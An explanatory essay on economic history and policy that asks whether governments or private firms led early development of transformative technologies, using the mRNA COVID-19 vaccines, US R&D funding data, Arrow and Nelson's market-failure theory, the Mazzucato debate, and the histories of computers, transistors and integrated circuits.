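# States and firms as leaders in the early development of transformative technologies

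## What does it mean for a state or a firm to lead?

A transformative technology changes the way much of an economy works, or the balance of military power between states. Electricity, the computer and the atomic bomb are standard examples, and many people in industry and government expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. The US government built the first atomic bombs, while private firms build today's most capable AI systems. Most other cases lie between these two, and the balance between state and firm affects how a government can govern the technology. A government that pays for the work can attach conditions to the money, and one that runs the work can decide who learns of the results. If a government first encounters the technology as a product on sale, it has to rely on legislation, its influence as a customer, and the firm's willingness to cooperate.

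### Invention, first product and spread

Many transformative technologies are also what economists call general purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), defined these by three conditions: many sectors use the technology as an input, it has room for continued technical improvement, and each improvement makes research and development (R&D) in those sectors more productive. Their examples were the steam engine and the electric motor, with semiconductors and computers as likely counterparts in their own time. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, so a general purpose technology need not be a machine. Some transformative technologies are not general purpose. The atomic bomb, for example, changed the balance of military power,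 but no industry used it as an input.

A breakthrough is the first working demonstration of a capability that others then build on. It usually comes well before the first successful product, and wide use comes later still. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, show how long the gap between breakthrough and product can be. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers first tested such a vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013, and that US regulators authorised the first two for emergency use in December 2020. Use then spread quickly by comparison, and about 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine. The breakthrough could arguably be the mouse experiment, or a 2005 discovery about how to keep the immune system from attacking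 synthetic mRNA. People who disagree about whether a university or a company "invented" these vaccines may just be dating the technology differently.

### Four kinds of leadership

The word "leadership" is ambiguous too. It can mean paying for the work, directing it, carrying it out, or being the first to buy the result. Directing means choosing the goal and the design, and deciding when to change course or stop. A government can arrange to be the first buyer by promising to buy a product years before it exists. This is a form of procurement, the government purchase of goods and services, and it reduces the firm's risk without funding the research itself.

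One organisation can hold all four roles, as a ministry does when it pays its own laboratory to build a weapon for its own army. More often the roles fall to different parties, and much of the long quarrel over states and markets comes from counting different ones. Eesley, in *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'* (2026), describes two standard stories about Silicon Valley: in one the market built it, in the other DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did. Both have facts behind them, since federal agencies paid for much of the early research and private firms turned it into products. (The internet has a similar history.)

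Eesley, who teaches management science at Stanford, thinks that both stories leave out the organisations between the laboratory and the market, such as university licensing offices, and that without them the same federal money would have produced only papers. The second claim is about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a particular source of funding, project or rule. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so historians and economists can at best find a comparison that stands in for it. Eesley offers parallel successes, from MIT to Taiwan, but no example of a well-funded region that lacked such organisations and failed.

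### The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19

The COVID-19 vaccines make a good worked example, although they are not obviously a transformative technology in the sense above. Researchers have traced the public money behind them grant by grant, and two very similar products reached the public in the same month after being financed in different ways. One came from the American company Moderna, and the other from the German company BioNTech in partnership with Pfizer, a much larger American firm. Both deliver mRNA instructions for the virus's surface "spike" protein, so that the body makes the protein and learns to recognise it.

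Lalani and colleagues identified four inventions that both vaccines needed. The first is the lipid nanoparticle, a tiny fatty shell that protects the mRNA and carries it into cells. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered it with significant funding from the Canadian government. The second is chemically modified mRNA, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania developed after more than a decade of work. The third is the finding that a vaccine should present the spike in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, which came from research that Barney Graham led at Vanderbilt University and then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The fourth is the technique for combining these parts into a vaccine that is safe and effective in people.

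These inventions are also examples of what economists call spillovers, benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. Canadian taxpayers helped fund the development of the fatty shell, and firms in the United States and Germany sold vaccines that depended on it. Spillovers are the usual economic argument for public funding of research, because a firm has little reason to pay for benefits it cannot collect.

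To estimate what the US government spent on the four inventions, Lalani and colleagues listed 205 scientists connected with them and found 2,676 NIH grants linked to those scientists' papers. They counted a grant as directly related only if one of the 205 led the project and its title and abstract were about one of the inventions or COVID-19, and 34 grants met both conditions. Directly related funding from 1985 to 2019 totaled $337 million in 2022 dollars: $116 million from these 34 grants, $148 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for medicines against public health emergencies, and $72 million from the Defense Department.

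The $337 million total depends heavily on the counting rule, which excludes another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, that met only one of the two conditions. The count also leaves out funding from foreign governments, including Canada's, so the total is best read as a minimum. About two thirds of this pre-pandemic money paid for work by firms rather than by public or university laboratories. BARDA's share was a 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine, and the Defense Department funded Moderna and another company, CureVac.

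BioNTech and Moderna had also spent years working on mRNA technology for other diseases. In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compared the two firms' publications, patent applications and clinical trials with those of a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. Okuyama credits the two firms' speed in 2020 to their earlier experience as well as to government support.

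After the pandemic began, Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership financed their vaccines differently. BARDA paid about $1.7 billion towards Moderna's clinical trials. Sarpatwari (2023) told a US Senate committee that federal support for the trials was over $2 billion; the difference may be due to a further $490 million that NIH spent on separate trials. The government also gave Moderna an advance purchase contract worth $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no US money for development, but in July 2020 it and BioNTech announced that the US government would pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses, on delivery and only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Germany's research ministry awarded BioNTech up to €375 million for development in September 2020.

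| Role | Moderna | BioNTech | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for development | US government (about $1.7 billion for trials), after earlier investment and smaller public awards | Investors, Pfizer, and the German government (up to €375 million) | Pfizer |
| Directed the work | Moderna, with NIH scientists on the design and US agencies on the trials | BioNTech, jointly with Pfizer from 2020 | Pfizer, jointly with BioNTech |
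| Carried it out | Moderna and NIH | BioNTech: design and early development | Pfizer: most of the late trials and much of the manufacturing |
| Bought first | US government ($1.5 billion in advance) | Governments, through joint orders with Pfizer | Governments; the first US order was $1.95 billion |

Direction is the hardest of the four roles to document because influence over a design, unlike money, often leaves no record. The last row is the clearest, because no private customer took the risk of buying either vaccine before it worked.

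By March 2022 the US government had committed $10.8 billion to Moderna, $8.8 billion of it for vaccine doses, and $20.4 billion to Pfizer and BioNTech, nearly all for doses. Lalani and colleagues put total public investment at $31.9 billion. Purchases make up 92% of that total and research and development before the pandemic about 1%, so it mostly reflects what the state spent as a customer and does not prove that the state developed the vaccines.

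A political dispute over Moderna's prices involved the same confusion of roles. In 2023 the company planned to raise its price from $26 a dose to between $110 and $130. Sarpatwari told the senators that taxpayers had created much of the vaccine's value and that Moderna was not entitled to all of it. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, argued more broadly that the government should set terms early, while it is still providing the money. Both based their case on the government's funding, its role as first buyer and the work of NIH's own scientists. A defender of the company could cite Okuyama's evidence about who did the years of technical work. Neither account refutes the other, and the history alone cannot settle what share of the price each contribution deserves, because that is a question of fairness and incentives.

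Comparing the two vaccines gives a rough idea of what difference American development money made in 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech did without it and reached authorisation in the same month as Moderna, so a firm of Pfizer's size evidently did not need it. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, might have needed it. Both vaccines drew on the earlier public research and had large government orders, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without the research or the orders.

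### Who pays for research in the United States

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government statistical agency, separates two of the four roles by recording who funds R&D and who performs it. Its *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) divides R&D into basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view; applied research, which seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

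Federal R&D funding peaked as a share of the economy in 1964, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). The newest totals are estimates for 2024 from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. To separate research from development, the table below combines data from both sources with NCSES's *Federal Funding for Research Increased from 2010 to 2022*, NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* and the totals in the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025). Several of the percentages were calculated from these sources, and the split is approximate because NCSES has changed its methods over the decades and models part of the data.

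| | 1964 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of all R&D funding | 67% | 19% (2024) |
| Business share of all R&D funding | 31% | 75% (2024) |
| Federal share of funding for basic and applied research | 63% | 34% (2022) |
| Federal share of funding for experimental development | 69% | 11% (2022) |
| Part of federal R&D money that went to work done by businesses | 57% | 19% (2024) |

Federal R&D funding rose from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, in constant 2017 dollars. Business funding grew much faster and overtook federal funding in 1980. In 2023, business funding was 2.56% of gross domestic product, compared with 0.62% for federal funding.

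The last row of the table matters most for deciding who leads. In 1964 the federal government paid for two thirds of American R&D, but private firms carried out more than half of what it paid for. Whether the state or firms led that system therefore depends on whether leadership is judged by funding or by the laboratories and engineers that did the work. Since then, the government's R&D spending has shifted from firms towards universities, whose federal funding grew from $6 billion to $46 billion, and towards its own laboratories and research centres.

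The figures also show that the US government has funded a great deal of development as well as research. In 1964 it paid for an even larger share of development than of research, and development still took 49% of the R&D money that federal agencies committed in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). *Innovation Lightbulb*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a common account in which public money typically seeds early ideas and private money concentrates on late-stage research and commercialisation. That account fits recent decades fairly well, but not 1964. The figures would also miss most of what the government spent on the COVID-19 vaccines, because orders for finished goods do not count as R&D.

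Basic research is the only type of R&D in which the federal government is still the largest funder. It paid for the majority of American basic research from 1953, when the data begin, until 2012. In 2024 it paid for 40% and business for 34%. Companies spent only about 6% of their R&D money on basic research in 2023, but their total R&D spending has grown so large that this amount comes close to the federal contribution.

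## Why would a state, or a firm, get there first?

Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow, in a 1962 paper on invention, explained why firms put so little money into basic research. Both economists were connected with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and their papers are still the usual starting point for the case that the state should lead. The case for firms starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which line of research will work.

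### Why firms turn down research that is worth doing

Nelson asked who collects the benefit of a discovery. Basic research often proves useful in fields far from the one where it began, and may take many years to lead to a product. A company with a wide range of products has a better chance of using the results. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, gives the example of the chemical company Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind. Unlike most firms, Du Pont could expect almost any advance in chemistry to help one of its businesses, and Carothers's work led to nylon.

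Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a market would produce too little of it. The first is that firms bear the risk of failed research and cannot insure against it, because an insurer cannot tell bad luck from lack of effort and a fully insured firm would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

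Information is also hard to sell. Buyers do not know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Rivals can learn from a product once it is on the market, and employees take their knowledge to new jobs. Arrow's example is the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, the discoverer should be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every researcher who then tests related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those researchers find. No workable patent system could track all these uses and benefits.

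Information costs almost nothing to share. Any price above that cost keeps some people from using it, so even a firm that can charge for its discovery leaves it underused. Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, because its results are useful only as an input to further research.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing $3 billion in benefits to society. Its expected value to society, the chance of success multiplied by the value of success, is $300 million, or three times the cost. A firm that could capture only 20% of the benefits would have an expected value of $60 million, so it would decline the project. It would need to capture one third of the benefits to break even on average.

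Even at 40%, the firm has a nine in ten chance of losing its $100 million, so a small company might still refuse. A government that funds hundreds of such projects can absorb the loss of any one.

Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as two basic tools for closing this kind of gap. In the example, either a subsidy of just over $40 million or a promise to pay just over $400 million for a successful result would bring in the firm that captures 20%. The two have the same expected cost, but the promise leaves the risk of failure with the firm, much as the US order for Pfizer's vaccine did.

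A stronger patent might raise the firm's share from 20% to 40% without any public spending. But it would also let the firm charge more, and higher prices would turn some users away. If that cut the total benefit from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, the firm's expected value would be $100 million, just enough to cover its cost.

The forum post *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much of it?* points to a puzzle in this theory. It puts the innovator's share of the value at about 2%, and notes that the government of a large economy can recover much more through taxes. At 2%, the project in the example would be worth $6 million to the firm, yet businesses pay for three quarters of American R&D. Part of the answer may be that 2% is an average and firms choose the projects where they expect to keep more. In that case, the theory better explains which projects firms neglect than how much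 R&D they do.

### Does the market favour small inventions?

Arrow also compared an inventor's reward with the benefit to society, using a model that is especially relevant to transformative technologies. In the model, many firms compete to make a product. An outside inventor finds a cheaper way to make it and charges the firms a royalty on each unit. The royalty cannot exceed the saving per unit, because the firms can go back to the old method.

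As a numerical example of Arrow's algebra, suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and people buy 40 units at that price and 10 more for every $1 the price falls. The table compares a small invention with a large one.

| | Cost falls from $10 to $8 | Cost falls from $10 to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor's royalties in a competitive industry | $80 | $360 |
| Gain to inventor and buyers together | $80 | $460 |
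| Gain if the product sold at its new cost | $100 | $640 |
| Extra profit if a monopolist made the same invention | $50 | $320 |

The inventor collects all of the actual gain from the small invention. With the large one, the inventor earns the most by letting the price fall to $8, which gives buyers a $100 gain that the inventor cannot collect. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

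The last row bears on which firms are likely to make a breakthrough. A monopolist gains less from either invention than an outside inventor does, because it sells fewer units and was already making a profit. Arrow allowed that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of its research, which would strengthen its incentive to invent.

### Arrow's doubts about public funding

Arrow concluded that the government, or another body that does not depend on profit, would have to pay for research. He was less confident that governments would do this well. He saw no good way to decide how much to spend, and he cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch's view that governments avoid risky inventions and centralise too much.

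In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, Hitch wrote that before the Second World War, companies built prototype aircraft with their own money and the Army Air Corps flew them. The winner received a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and then paid that company's costs plus a fee. Companies therefore had a reason to make optimistic promises, and competition ended once the Air Force signed the contract. Hitch thought the new system was inefficient but had no practical replacement for it, because developing an aircraft or missile now cost between $500 million and $2 billion, more than any aircraft company could risk.

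### Mazzucato's entrepreneurial state

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks the theory of market failure gives the state too small a role. In her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*, she argued that public agencies have created whole markets by choosing a direction and making the early, risky investments that firms would not. *Building the Entrepreneurial State* likewise argues that policy should shape the direction of innovation as well as its rate, and consider who receives the rewards as well as who bears the risks.

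Mazzucato makes a stronger claim than Arrow, whose argument would let a government pay for research and leave scientists to decide what to study. If she is right, the government also has to choose which technologies to pursue, because firms will not start until someone else has done the early work.

In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015), Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Milan, objected that Mazzucato treats unintended effects of government spending as deliberate policy. He argued that DARPA's spending on computer networks was defence spending, and that she had not shown that anyone in government foresaw the commercial internet. She also traced the iPhone's touchscreen to Wayne Westerman, a doctoral student with a National Science Foundation scholarship. The foundation supported about 2,000 other students a year in the same way, and Mingardi did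 not think that funding Westerman's doctorate amounted to planning the iPhone.

He was also unconvinced by her account of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which requires federal agencies to spend part of their research budgets on small firms. He wrote that her book does not name a single technology that took off because of an SBIR grant. Another of her examples, the law that encourages companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, was an attempt to correct a market failure, which is the approach she wanted to go beyond.

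Mingardi also thought Mazzucato's evidence covered too short a period. Government spending in most Western democracies grew from about 10% of the economy to more than 40% during the twentieth century, so some of it was bound to go to work connected with an important invention. Before then, private companies built the early railways, and Britain industrialised without large public investment in R&D.

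In a profile published by the IMF in 2020, Mazzucato said her critics ignore how often governments have supported technologies at the risky early stages. She gave the example of GPS, on which the US government spent billions of dollars long before taxi companies such as Uber depended on it. She denied that she wants central planning. She thinks the state should give the economy direction, invest early, and make sure that citizens share the benefits, for example through lower prices for medicines that public research made possible.

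GPS is a better example for her than the touchscreen, because the government set out to build a navigation system and did so. But it wasn't trying to create a taxi industry, so the example shows that a state reached a technology first, not that it foresaw the market. Whether the state intended a result matters little when deciding who made a breakthrough, but it matters a great deal when deciding what a government should do next. If the great successes were by-products, a government should probably fund many capable people and give them few instructions, but if they came from well-chosen missions, it should choose more missions.

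Sanders, Stam and Thurik take a position between the two in *The Entrepreneurial State Cannot Deliver Without an Entrepreneurial Society*. They accept Mazzucato's facts and agree that states can mobilise talent and money for problems that markets will not solve on their own, such as climate change, but they doubt that the state can deliver results unless the society around it is entrepreneurial too. Mazzucato had stated the dependence the other way round in *An Entrepreneurial Society Needs an Entrepreneurial State*. The two claims are compatible, and Eesley's point about the organisations between laboratory and market is consistent with both.

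In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) himself wrote that he still agreed with most of his early work but had come to think it distorting to explain universities and public laboratories only as a response to market failure. They have their own traditions and ways of working, and market failure does not explain why these institutions work well.

### Local knowledge and the discipline of loss

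People who favour firms often begin with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner lacks the detailed knowledge people have of their own trade and circumstances. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, uses this argument to explain why planned economies could run standardised production but struggled when technology became uncertain. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but Zelenograd, its centrally controlled centre for electronics, could not match the open experimentation of Silicon Valley.

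Arthur Diamond, an economist at the University of Nebraska, argues similarly in the IMF profile that officials are less immersed in a problem than entrepreneurs and less free to follow a hunch. Mazzucato replied that the US government set up DARPA precisely to take risks.

Frey's evidence separates central control from dispersed effort more clearly than it separates states from firms. In Japan, one of his cases, close coordination among private companies favoured steadily improving existing products over creating new ones. He also credits the American government's antitrust policy with opening the computer and telephone industries to newcomers. He warns that a few dominant firms could hold back AI just as a planning ministry could.

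A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, so it has a reason to change course or stop. Mingardi argues that public spending usually lacks such feedback, and that everyone has to pay for a government's mistakes. He and Mazzucato disagree about Solyndra, an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 despite government support and $1.1 billion from private investors. The price of raw silicon had collapsed, and competing solar panels had become much cheaper than anyone predicted. Mazzucato blamed investors for losing patience, since in her view every energy technology has needed long government support. Mingardi replied that investors' judgements, however dreary, help to show which technologies will be useful to anyone.

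Solyndra's failure is weak evidence for either side. Private investors made the same bet as the government, so the case does not show that officials choose worse than investors do. Nor does it show that solar power needed more patience, because Solyndra had backed the wrong design and failed while other companies' panels were getting cheaper. Governments can also make companies bear the losses from such mistakes, as the Air Corps did when it made aircraft companies pay for their own prototypes.

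### One large project or several small ones?

If nobody can tell which design will work, it helps to try several. Nelson's 1959 survey of invention gives many examples of experts predicting badly. RAND's researchers found that cost estimates made from paper designs of military equipment were often wrong by a factor of five or more. Two musicians invented Kodachrome colour film, and in a study of fifty important twentieth-century inventions, more than half came from people who were not doing research under a company's direction.

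Suppose five teams each spend $100 million on separate attempts at the project described earlier, and each has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, so that one team's failure doesn't change the others' chances, the probability that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the chance of at least one success is about 41%. A single central project that spends the same $500 million is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 41%. It might be if the work needs one very large plant, or if separate teams would waste money repeating each other's mistakes.

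The advantage of having several teams depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose all five teams rely on the same scientific assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 41% to 34%. If the teams were so alike that they always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 10%, so five firms that copy one another have little advantage over one ministry.

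Arrow's problem also applies here, because a market may not supply all five attempts. Suppose firms can capture 40% of the $3 billion benefit, and those that succeed share it equally. With four firms, each can expect about $103 million, slightly more than its cost. With five, each could expect only about $98 million, less than its cost, so the fifth firm stays out. Yet a fifth attempt would be worth about $197 million to society, because it would raise the chance of at least one success by 6.6 percentage points.

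A government can pay for parallel attempts itself. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could not agree on the best way to produce material for a bomb, and the project's leaders pursued five methods at once. By Nelson's account, the first method to produce uranium-235 in useful quantities had looked relatively unpromising at the start.

A central funder cannot easily provide a second opinion on its own choices. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, failed to interest his government in testing his jet engine design. He raised money through a small investment bank instead, and by the middle of 1939 his company had spent about $100,000 and shown that the engine was practical. Making it usable in aircraft cost many times as much, and the company had neither the money nor the experience. The British government took over the development in 1941.

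*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) set out when a government should copy this variety. In Nelson's model, parallel projects make more sense when the advance sought is large, when it is unclear which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. They also make more sense in the early stages, before the expensive work begins. On that view, the case for many attempts is strongest before a breakthrough and weakens as costs rise.

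These calculations assume that somebody knows the chance of success is 10%. Nelson later regarded this assumption as the main weakness of his and Arrow's early work, because inventors often cannot imagine the path that events will take, let alone give it a probability. Such uncertainty makes it harder to justify a large bet on one plan, and harder for a firm to persuade investors that a long-term project will pay.

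### Where the two cases make different predictions

Either side can explain almost any single success after the event, since one can call it a successful mission and the other a lucky by-product. Over many cases, however, the two arguments lead to different expectations.

| What to observe | Case for the state | Case for firms |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs without public money | Rare, especially where the benefits are widely spread or far off | Common, as with the early railways |
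| Firms' own R&D when public funding rises | It rises, because firms build on public results | It falls, because public money replaces private money |
| Results of programmes with a set goal | Mostly the results the programme aimed at | Mostly by-products that nobody planned |
| Projects that lose money | Private investors often leave before a good technology is ready | Governments often keep paying for a bad one |
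| Firms that can capture more of the benefit | They move into earlier and riskier research | Newcomers still make more of the breakthroughs than dominant firms do |

Researchers have tested the prediction about firms' own R&D most directly. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a World Bank review of recent studies, which found that public funding leads firms to invest more in R&D. Mingardi cites the economist Scott Wallsten, who argued that SBIR grants displaced private investment. Both could be right. A grant to a university can give firms new results to build on, whereas a grant to a company with a promising product may only replace money it would have raised elsewhere.

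## Who led the early development of computers, chips and the internet?

The American computer industry grew on government research grants, development contracts and orders, along with a great deal of private money. People on both sides of the argument about states and firms find support in its history because the government's role varied from one invention to the next. The table covers the years before ordinary private customers became the main buyers.

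| | Paid for the first work | Directed it | Carried it out | Bought first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers | Mostly the armed forces and other agencies, with some firms' own money | Military sponsors and the engineers they funded | Universities, government laboratories and firms | Government agencies, for large machines |
| Transistor | AT&T, from telephone charges | Bell Labs | Bell Labs | Private firms and the armed forces |
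| Integrated circuit | Texas Instruments and Fairchild | The two firms | The two firms | NASA and the Air Force, through contractors |
| Internet | The US Defense Department, then the National Science Foundation | Agency managers and the researchers they funded | Universities and private contractors | No sale at first: agencies paid for the network and researchers used it |

### Electronic computers

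In Britain the state filled all four roles. During the Second World War, engineers at the Post Office, then a government department, built Colossus, an electronic machine that codebreakers at Bletchley Park used against German military ciphers. The government kept the work secret for decades, so no company could openly build on it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, Britain was still a serious competitor in the early years. But it had to rebuild after the war, while American firms had a fast-growing home market.

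The US Army paid a team at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first American electronic computer. It could do 5,000 operations a second, and its first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Its chief designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, founded a company in 1946 to sell computers to businesses, but the first orders for their new machine, the Univac, came from the government. The National Bureau of Standards, which handled computer purchases for other agencies, ordered one for the Census Bureau and two for the Air Force. The company still ran short of money, and the office-machine maker Remington Rand bought it in 1950, a year before the first Univac was ready.

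IBM, which had about 90% of the American market for punched-card machines, at first avoided government research contracts in electronics because it wanted to keep the rights to its inventions. It developed electronic calculators by itself, and in the first half of the 1950s it shipped more than 5,000 of one model, the 604, while Remington Rand delivered 14 Univacs. The 604 was much simpler than the Univac, but its sales are good evidence that a firm could bring electronics to business customers without federal research money. In 1950 IBM decided that it could not keep up with the government-funded national effort and began to seek federal contracts.

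Its most important contract was for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system that fed radar signals into computers so that operators could track Soviet bombers. The SAGE computer descended from Whirlwind, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, who led the work, turned it into a general-purpose computer that could respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate was almost $3 million. As the National Research Council recounts, Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics by 1949, and the office then planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

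George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, realised that Whirlwind could do what he needed and persuaded the Air Force to support it. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on the machine, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million. Forrester got a second opinion from another branch of the armed forces, without having to turn to private investors as Whittle had for his jet engine. A government with several independent funders can avoid some of the dangers of central control.

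MIT and IBM designed the production version of the SAGE computer together. IBM built 56 of them, earned over $500 million from them, and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak. It also gained early experience with magnetic-core memory, which Forrester's group had developed for Whirlwind. This remained the dominant form of computer memory until 1973. IBM later drew on SAGE technology for SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964.

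Other companies also benefited. MIT licensed core memory widely, and Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation on the same technology. By 1963, the nonprofit company that wrote the SAGE software had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers. Arrow had named workers changing employers as one reason a firm cannot keep the full value of its research, and in this case the Air Force had paid for the training.

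SAGE was built for defence, but its greatest benefit was probably its help to the computer industry. It cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, and by the time the last centre opened in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the most feared threat. Its help to the computer industry fits Mingardi's view that many of the state's successes were by-products.

The government provided about three quarters of the money in the computer field in the 1950s, and federal contracts funded more than half of IBM's R&D. IBM built its first large scientific computer, the 701, partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to buy at least one. But the government did not create the business market, whose early customers included banks and insurance companies. By the early 1960s, the industry could survive without federal funding and orders.

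### The transistor and the 1956 settlement

The transistor, a small solid device that switches or amplifies an electric current, made computers smaller and more reliable than vacuum tubes could. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947. AT&T was a private firm, but regulators had given it a monopoly, which let it fund research through a charge on customers' bills. The National Research Council notes that people often consider this research quasi-public for that reason.

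Bell Labs therefore had two advantages that most firms lack. Its funding was secure, and AT&T could use almost any improvement in electronics somewhere in its network, as Du Pont could with advances in chemistry. The government did not fund or direct the invention of the transistor, but the Defense Department later funded about 25% of Bell Labs' transistor research during the 1950s. Makers of hearing aids were among the first private customers, and the armed forces soon became large buyers.

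The government influenced the transistor mainly through antitrust law. The Justice Department had accused AT&T of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment, and in 1956 they settled the case with a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties. Bell Labs had already been licensing the transistor for a fee, so the decree made the technology cheaper to use.

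*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. It estimated that free licensing increased the number of later inventions that built on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

In the published version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) reported that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still dominated that market, so a newcomer that could use Bell's patents for free may have had few customers to sell to. The estimate covers all of Bell's patents, not just those on the transistor. It also assumes that if Bell's patents had not been made free, interest in them would have changed in the same way as interest in the matched patents.

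The Justice Department settled a similar case against IBM a day after it settled with AT&T. IBM had to sell its machines as well as rent them, help other companies enter the business of servicing them, and license its current and future patents at reasonable rates. The head of the antitrust division called the cases "part of one program to open up the electronics field." These settlements support Frey's point that antitrust policy opened the industry to newcomers. They also show that a state can do a lot to spread a technology without having led its invention.

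### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild applied for patents on it in February and July 1959. Each firm chose the project and paid its own inventor, while the Army was backing a different way to make electronics smaller.

The state was the first buyer of integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use Fairchild's circuits, and the Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) cites the analyst Anna Slomovic's conclusion that these two decisions brought the circuits into large-scale production. The state often bought through other firms. Texas Instruments, for example,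 won its Minuteman work from a division of North American Aviation.

The table shows how the market changed. The government figures come from History of Computer Communications, an online history that took them from Nelson's *Government and Technical Progress*. The column for other buyers is the difference between the first two columns.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Bought by others ($ million) | Government share |
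|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

In the first four years the government bought $111 million of the $140 million shipped, or 79%. Its purchases kept growing, but other buyers' purchases grew faster and overtook them in 1967.

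The two programmes could accept high prices because weight mattered so much in a missile or spacecraft. Leslie Berlin, a historian at Stanford, says the Defense Department was "willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit." Most businesses could keep using separate transistors, which were heavier but cheaper.

Early orders lowered costs mainly by giving manufacturers practice. A factory makes many circuits at once on a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, and throws away the ones that fail. Suppose it costs $200 to process a wafer with 100 circuits. If 10 of them work, each working circuit costs $20. If experience raises that number to 50, each costs $4. Large orders also spread the cost of equipment over more circuits. As prices fell, customers who cared less about weight began to buy, and their orders gave manufacturers more practice.

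Apollo's suppliers delivered about 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, so the whole order was worth roughly $4 million to $6 million. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) shows that a simple Fairchild circuit cost 99 cents by November 1965. Spacecraft parts needed much stricter testing, so the price of similar parts fell less than these figures suggest.

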